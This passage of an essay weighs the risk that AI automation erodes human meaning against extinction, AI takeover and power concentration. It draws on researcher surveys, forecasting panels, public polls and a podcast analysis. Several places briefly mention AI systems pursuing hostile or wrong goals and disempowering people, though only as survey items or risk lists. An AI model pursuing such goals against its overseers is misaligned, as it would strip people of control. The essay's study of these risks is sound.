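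The effect of power on meaning could be larger. Suppose people never regain meaning in the 10% of surviving futures where a small group takes control, but regain it within a century in all the others. With the same 40% chance of losing a tenth of life's value, the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.0038. That would add about 13% to the case for working on power concentration, unless the 30% already included it. About 99.9% of the expected loss of meaning would then be in futures where people had lost power.

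On those assumptions, a longtermist who cared only about meaning should work mainly on preventing the loss of power. This conclusion assumes that people need political power to recover. If their children would adapt under any government, preventing a dictatorship would do little to shorten the loss of meaning, though there would be many other reasons to prevent one.

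## How AI researchers, forecasters and the public rate the risk

The probabilities in these calculations are only illustrations. Several teams have collected the views of AI researchers, forecasters and the public on the same risks, though few have asked about loss of meaning.

### Last on a list of eleven

The most direct comparison is in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. The paper reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. The team asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years.

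The most common concern was the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, which 86% of respondents thought deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The next most common were the manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%), and worsening economic inequality (71%).

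One scenario was that near-full automation of labour would make people struggle to find meaning in their lives. Fewer respondents chose "extreme concern" for this than for any other scenario, but more than 30% thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern, as was true of every scenario.

This ranking counts against treating loss of meaning as a top priority. But the scenario just above it, in tenth place, was one in which powerful AI systems pursue the wrong goals and people have less say over decisions. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh. Anyone who uses the list to dismiss loss of meaning would have to dismiss AI takeover almost as readily.

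Many AI researchers considered a catastrophe plausible. Grace and colleagues asked them about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, and the mean was 9%. The survey also included three more direct questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Depending on the wording, the median answer was 5% or 10%, and between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

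On almost any moral view, a 5% chance of extinction is a much larger expected loss than widespread deepfakes, so respondents probably weren't ranking the scenarios by expected loss. They rated only how much concern each one deserved, which could reflect how likely it was or how disastrous it would be. Someone who thinks people will almost certainly lose a little meaning might choose "a little concern", and so might someone who thinks the loss would be terrible but is only 2% likely. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate likelihood from severity. Deepfakes had an advantage in these ratings because they already existed in 2023.

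The thirty-year limit probably also lowered the ranking of loss of meaning, because people would lose meaning only after near-full automation. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked the same about every occupation, the date was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. The scenario about meaning mentioned the automation of labour, which is closer to the second wording, so many respondents may have expected people to still have jobs in 2053, when the thirty years end.

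The scenario in which near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless ranked ninth, two places above loss of meaning. Doubts about when automation will arrive should lower concern about both equally, yet more respondents were extremely concerned about powerlessness. They seem to have thought that, once machines do nearly all the work, a loss of economic power is either more likely or more serious than a loss of meaning. This is the survey's most useful evidence for ranking the two risks, but the gap between them is small.

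All these answers are also from October 2023. Solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was among the few tasks that respondents thought AI probably wouldn't manage within ten years. OpenAI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than three years later. Researchers answering the same questions now might expect automation much sooner and worry more about its effect on meaning, but they might also worry more about extinction.

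Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found lower estimates of the chance that AI makes humanity extinct by 2100. The median AI expert said 3%, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, said 0.38%. If there is an even chance that people will lose meaning in a world that survives, the loss would have to be about 11% as bad as extinction to matter as much at a 5% extinction risk, but less than 1% as bad at a 0.38% risk. The ranking can therefore depend more on which extinction estimate a reader accepts than on anything these experts said about meaning.

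### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" The open question avoided giving them a list of scenarios, which can prompt people to worry about things they had never considered. The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand (Karanam, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*).

The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Worries about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control accounted for 4.0%, concentration of power for 3.9% and existential risk for 3.4%. Only 1.0% of answers, about 37, fell into a category that Karanam defines as "loss of human agency or meaning due to automation".

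Even that figure may be too high, because it combines two worries. The example Karanam gives is about humans losing power as AI systems become more capable, and doesn't mention meaning. The figure could also be too low, because a researcher who feared that unemployed people would feel useless might have written only "jobs", which the team would have counted under employment. But such answers are very unlikely to raise the count from 37 to several hundred.

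Karanam concludes that researchers are mostly preoccupied with everyday harms rather than human extinction, which is probably right about what they think of first. But Grace and colleagues found that most researchers gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 5% chance. A researcher can believe that and still name misinformation as her biggest worry, because she sees it every day and might be able to do something about it. People may have passed over loss of meaning because they don't see it every day or don't think they can do anything about it, so the low figure doesn't measure how bad they think it would be.

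The head of Anthropic had room to be more systematic. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Fortune (2026) covered in January, Amodei imagines that a country of 50 million geniuses suddenly appears, and lists what a national security adviser should worry about:

1. The geniuses might have hostile goals of their own.
2. Terrorists might use them to cause mass destruction.
3. A dictator or a company might use them to seize power.
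4. Even if they were peaceful, they might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in very few hands.
5. The speed of change might have harmful indirect effects.

Amodei's list of AI risks has human purpose as the last of three examples in its fifth section, after rapid advances in biology and unhealthy ways of living with AI, such as addiction to it. He doesn't say he ranked the risks by importance. The fifth section begins by supposing that people have dealt with all the earlier risks, so purpose comes late partly because people have to survive those risks before they can face a loss of purpose.

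Still, he gives purpose only a paragraph and discusses jobs in far more detail. He suggests that rich companies might keep paying employees long after they stop producing economic value. The biologist would welcome the salary, but she still wouldn't have any patients. He mainly hopes that trustworthy AI will help people foresee and prevent indirect problems, including the loss of purpose, which is the argument for waiting.

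Another of his examples also comes close to a loss of meaning. AI systems watch people constantly and tell them what to do and say, so that they lead good lives without freedom or "any pride of accomplishment". These people might still have jobs, but they would lose meaning because they had stopped making their own decisions. A better-designed assistant could leave those decisions to them.

Amodei also has a commercial interest in how people see these risks. Fortune notes that he often cites the "constitution" Anthropic wrote for its AI model Claude as a protection against several of them, and that this document helps set Anthropic apart from its competitors. His interests could draw his attention to dangers that better-behaved AI would reduce. Better behavior wouldn't reduce the risk of people becoming redundant, because a perfectly behaved machine would still do the biologist's job better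 than she could.

### Forecasts of disaster, health and happiness

Unlike a rating of concern, a forecast gives a probability or quantity that can be checked later. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and the public for such forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's May to June 2026 round, which covered catastrophes and authoritarian rule. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the results of the next round, held from June to July, on the benefits of AI.

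Forecasters answered many of the questions on the assumption that AI progress by 2030 was either slow or rapid. Slow progress means AI is still only a capable assistant, while rapid progress means it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, which is close to the world in which people might lose meaning. The table gives the median expert's forecasts, except in the last row, which covers most groups of forecasters.

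| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |
| World life satisfaction in 2040, from 0 to 10 | About 5.5 to 5.6 | About 5.5 to 5.6 |

These catastrophes needn't be existential, since a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive, and they might recover. The chance of extinction should therefore be lower than 10%, but the table doesn't cover a takeover in which AI systems leave most people alive but powerless.

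The panel also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would have authoritarian governments in 2040. China and Russia do now. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will too. This is only a partial measure of power concentration. It would include an authoritarian government that voters or protesters might bring down after ten years, and leave out a company that gained control over everyone else without abolishing elections. But forecasters who see a one-in-four chance of at least two more major economies becoming authoritarian don't regard the loss of political freedom as a remote danger.

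The forecast closest to meaning is of life satisfaction, which averaged 5.44 out of 10 worldwide in 2025. Most groups' median forecasts for 2040 rise only to about 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI advances, and no group's median exceeds 6.1 in any scenario. Experts expect people to be hardly any more satisfied even though they think rapid progress would save over a million lives a year by 2050 and more than double economic growth in rich countries.

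Forecasters who expect average life satisfaction to stay flat do not necessarily think a loss of meaning will cancel out AI's benefits. Some did warn of a "crisis in human purpose", but others thought that AI's wealth would not be widely shared. Many pointed out that world life satisfaction had barely moved during the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic, which is a reason to expect little change whatever one thinks about purpose.

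The forecasts don't rule out a loss of meaning either. If better health and higher incomes added 0.6 points to life satisfaction and a loss of purpose took away 0.5, the average would still rise from 5.44 to 5.54, within the range that most groups predicted.

People's satisfaction could also hold steady while their sense of purpose fell. Chan and colleagues treat the two as separate kinds of wellbeing, and the two diverged after the German layoffs. People in richer countries are more satisfied but less likely to say that their lives have meaning, so AI could spread this pattern by making the whole world richer.

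A large loss in a few countries can also have little effect on a world average. The German workers' satisfaction fell by about half a point on this scale. If an eighth of the world's people suffered the same fall because AI had replaced them, the average would drop by only about 0.06 points.

The forecasts are evidence against a sudden collapse that nearly everyone would notice. If almost everybody lost half a point with no offsetting gains, the average would drop to about 5, and most groups' medians are well above that. But 2040 may be too early for the worst effects, and a median doesn't show how many forecasters expected something much worse. The panel could learn more by forecasting the share of people who will say their lives have meaning, with separate forecasts for countries where AI has replaced most workers.

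### What the public says about jobs and purpose

Members of the public are more likely than AI researchers to bring up purpose when asked about a world without jobs. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world where robots and AI did almost all paid work, and 67% of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Ramamurti reported the figure in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, a December 2025 newsletter article, and Chan and colleagues also mention it.

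Few respondents welcomed the freedom to do whatever interested them. Younger people and people who hadn't voted in 2024 were keener, but fewer than 30% of them thought it would be good. Respondents tended to prefer a government job guarantee to a basic income, although people who had voted Democratic in both 2020 and 2024 leaned towards a basic income.

This is good evidence that Americans value jobs for more than the pay. But "purpose and dignity" combines two ideas, so someone who thought unemployment was humiliating could agree without believing that it made life meaningless. That humiliation might also fade if hardly anyone had a job.

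People may also be wrong about what they need. Most retirees manage well without a job, and in Jacobs's 2026 survey, about three quarters of workers in four countries said they would leave their jobs if they were paid their full salary or less to do so. The two results are consistent if many people think others need work more than they do. People seem to think about AI similarly. In an October 2025 study of 403 Americans (Travis M., *Study Report*, Clearer Thinking), 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves.

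Travis M. searched the internet for worries about AI and asked participants to rate sixteen of them. Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control, and the elimination of jobs. Loss of meaning wasn't on the list, nor was it among the other worries that Travis M. says became more prominent during the study, such as the environmental impact of data centres and a possible financial bubble. So people probably weren't discussing loss of meaning often online, or perhaps they discussed it as part of the worry about jobs.

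On average, participants rated fifteen of the sixteen worries above "somewhat concerned", with the exception of the possibility that AI systems themselves might suffer. They would probably have rated loss of meaning as fairly concerning too, had it been on the list. People who worried about one risk also tended to worry about the others, and a single general level of concern accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. A high rating for one risk is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that people consider it more serious than other risks. The same caution applies to the finding that 30% or more of researchers thought loss of meaning deserved serious concern.

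Politicians will probably hear about jobs before they hear about loss of meaning. In a May 2026 Milken Institute–Harris poll reported by Fortune (2026), Americans felt left behind on jobs, the AI issue that mattered most to them, and 80% wanted the government to start preparing workers. A government that responded with retraining or guaranteed jobs might protect some people's sense of purpose without treating it as a separate problem. Advocates of work on meaning can count on some public support for such policies, but because of that support they can't assume the problem will stay neglected once jobs disappear.

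### A popular subject, and often a hopeful one

In long conversations, people talk about purpose far more than the surveys would lead you to expect. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first posted in December 2025 and since revised, studied what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI's risks and effects between 2018 and March 2026. The researchers used several language models to pick out 1,943 conclusions and assign each to up to three of 107 topics.

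| Topic | Conclusions | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human identity, meaning and purpose | 396 | 45% | 28% | 27% |
| Alignment and control | 324 | 31% | 51% | 18% |
| Existential and extinction risk | 209 | 42% | 51% | 8% |
| Corporate and state power concentration | 138 | 18% | 73% | 9% |

Human identity, meaning and purpose was the second most common topic, after the pace of AI development. Guests mentioned it nearly twice as often as extinction, but they were much more hopeful about it. The number of pessimistic conclusions was almost the same for meaning (109), extinction (106) and power concentration (101).

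These figures show that meaning isn't an obscure subject, but they probably overstate how many people worry about losing it. The topic also covers human identity, so a guest who said AI would teach us what makes humans special could count towards the 396 without mentioning redundancy. Fridman asks philosophical questions as well as technical ones, so another host might have heard less about purpose. Koçak and colleagues also counted conclusions rather than guests, so one talkative guest could add several. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the arguments the models had extracted and accepted 196 without reservation, but their check didn't cover how the models had sorted the arguments by topic.

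Koçak and colleagues also compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction, employment and human relationships. People who disagreed about extinction or employment mostly had different expectations about what AI would do and what effects it would have. Disagreements about relationships were more often about values and definitions, such as whether a chatbot's company could count as real human connection. The sample was small, so this difference could be due to chance.

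Koçak and colleagues didn't analyse arguments about meaning in this way, but those arguments probably resemble the ones about relationships. Chapman and Danaher could agree on exactly what machines will do in 2050 and still disagree about whether the biologist's life has lost its meaning. If the two kinds of argument are alike, better evidence about AI will do more to settle the priority of extinction risk than the priority of loss of meaning.

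Some people do rank loss of meaning as the top risk. In *What if Everything Goes Right?*, published in the student magazine *Brown Political Review*, Burke (2026) suggests that the "true existential threat" may be the gradual collapse of people's sense of meaning and self-worth. He draws on the psychologists Morris Rosenberg and Claire McCullough, who argued that people feel they matter when others depend on them, regard them as important and pay attention to them.

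A machine that does everything better clearly threatens the first of these. But a child can still think her father is important and want his attention when he no longer earns anything or helps with her homework. Burke therefore gives a good reason to expect some loss, but he doesn't compare it with the death of everyone. Someone who calls loss of meaning the true existential threat needs to make that comparison.

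### What opinion can settle about priority

AI researchers know more than most people about what machines may soon be able to do, though Grace and colleagues warn that these researchers aren't experts in forecasting. Their opinions are therefore more useful for judging how soon people might become redundant than how people would feel about it. A psychologist who has followed retirees for twenty years is probably a better guide to those feelings. Neither the researchers nor the psychologist has special authority on whether meaning is subjective or how much weight future generations should get.

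If meaning depends on people's own attitudes, what the public say they need is direct evidence about what they could lose, even if they sometimes predict their feelings badly. Public opinion also affects which remedies are possible, since a government can introduce a job guarantee more easily when voters already favor one.

Only 37 of 3,718 researchers put loss of meaning first, so it may well be neglected, and it could be a high priority despite its low rating. But many problems are rightly neglected because they are small, and we can't tell whether this is one of them from the number of people who worry about it.

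Surveyors could ask more useful questions. They could ask respondents how many people would find their lives meaningful if AI went well and nobody needed human work. They could also ask for the highest chance of human extinction respondents would accept to prevent an otherwise certain loss of meaning. Someone who answered 2% would be judging the loss about 2% as bad as extinction, and her answer could replace one of the invented numbers in the expected-loss model. But a longtermist who expected people to regain meaning within a century might answer 0.001%, even if she and the first respondent agreed on every fact about AI.
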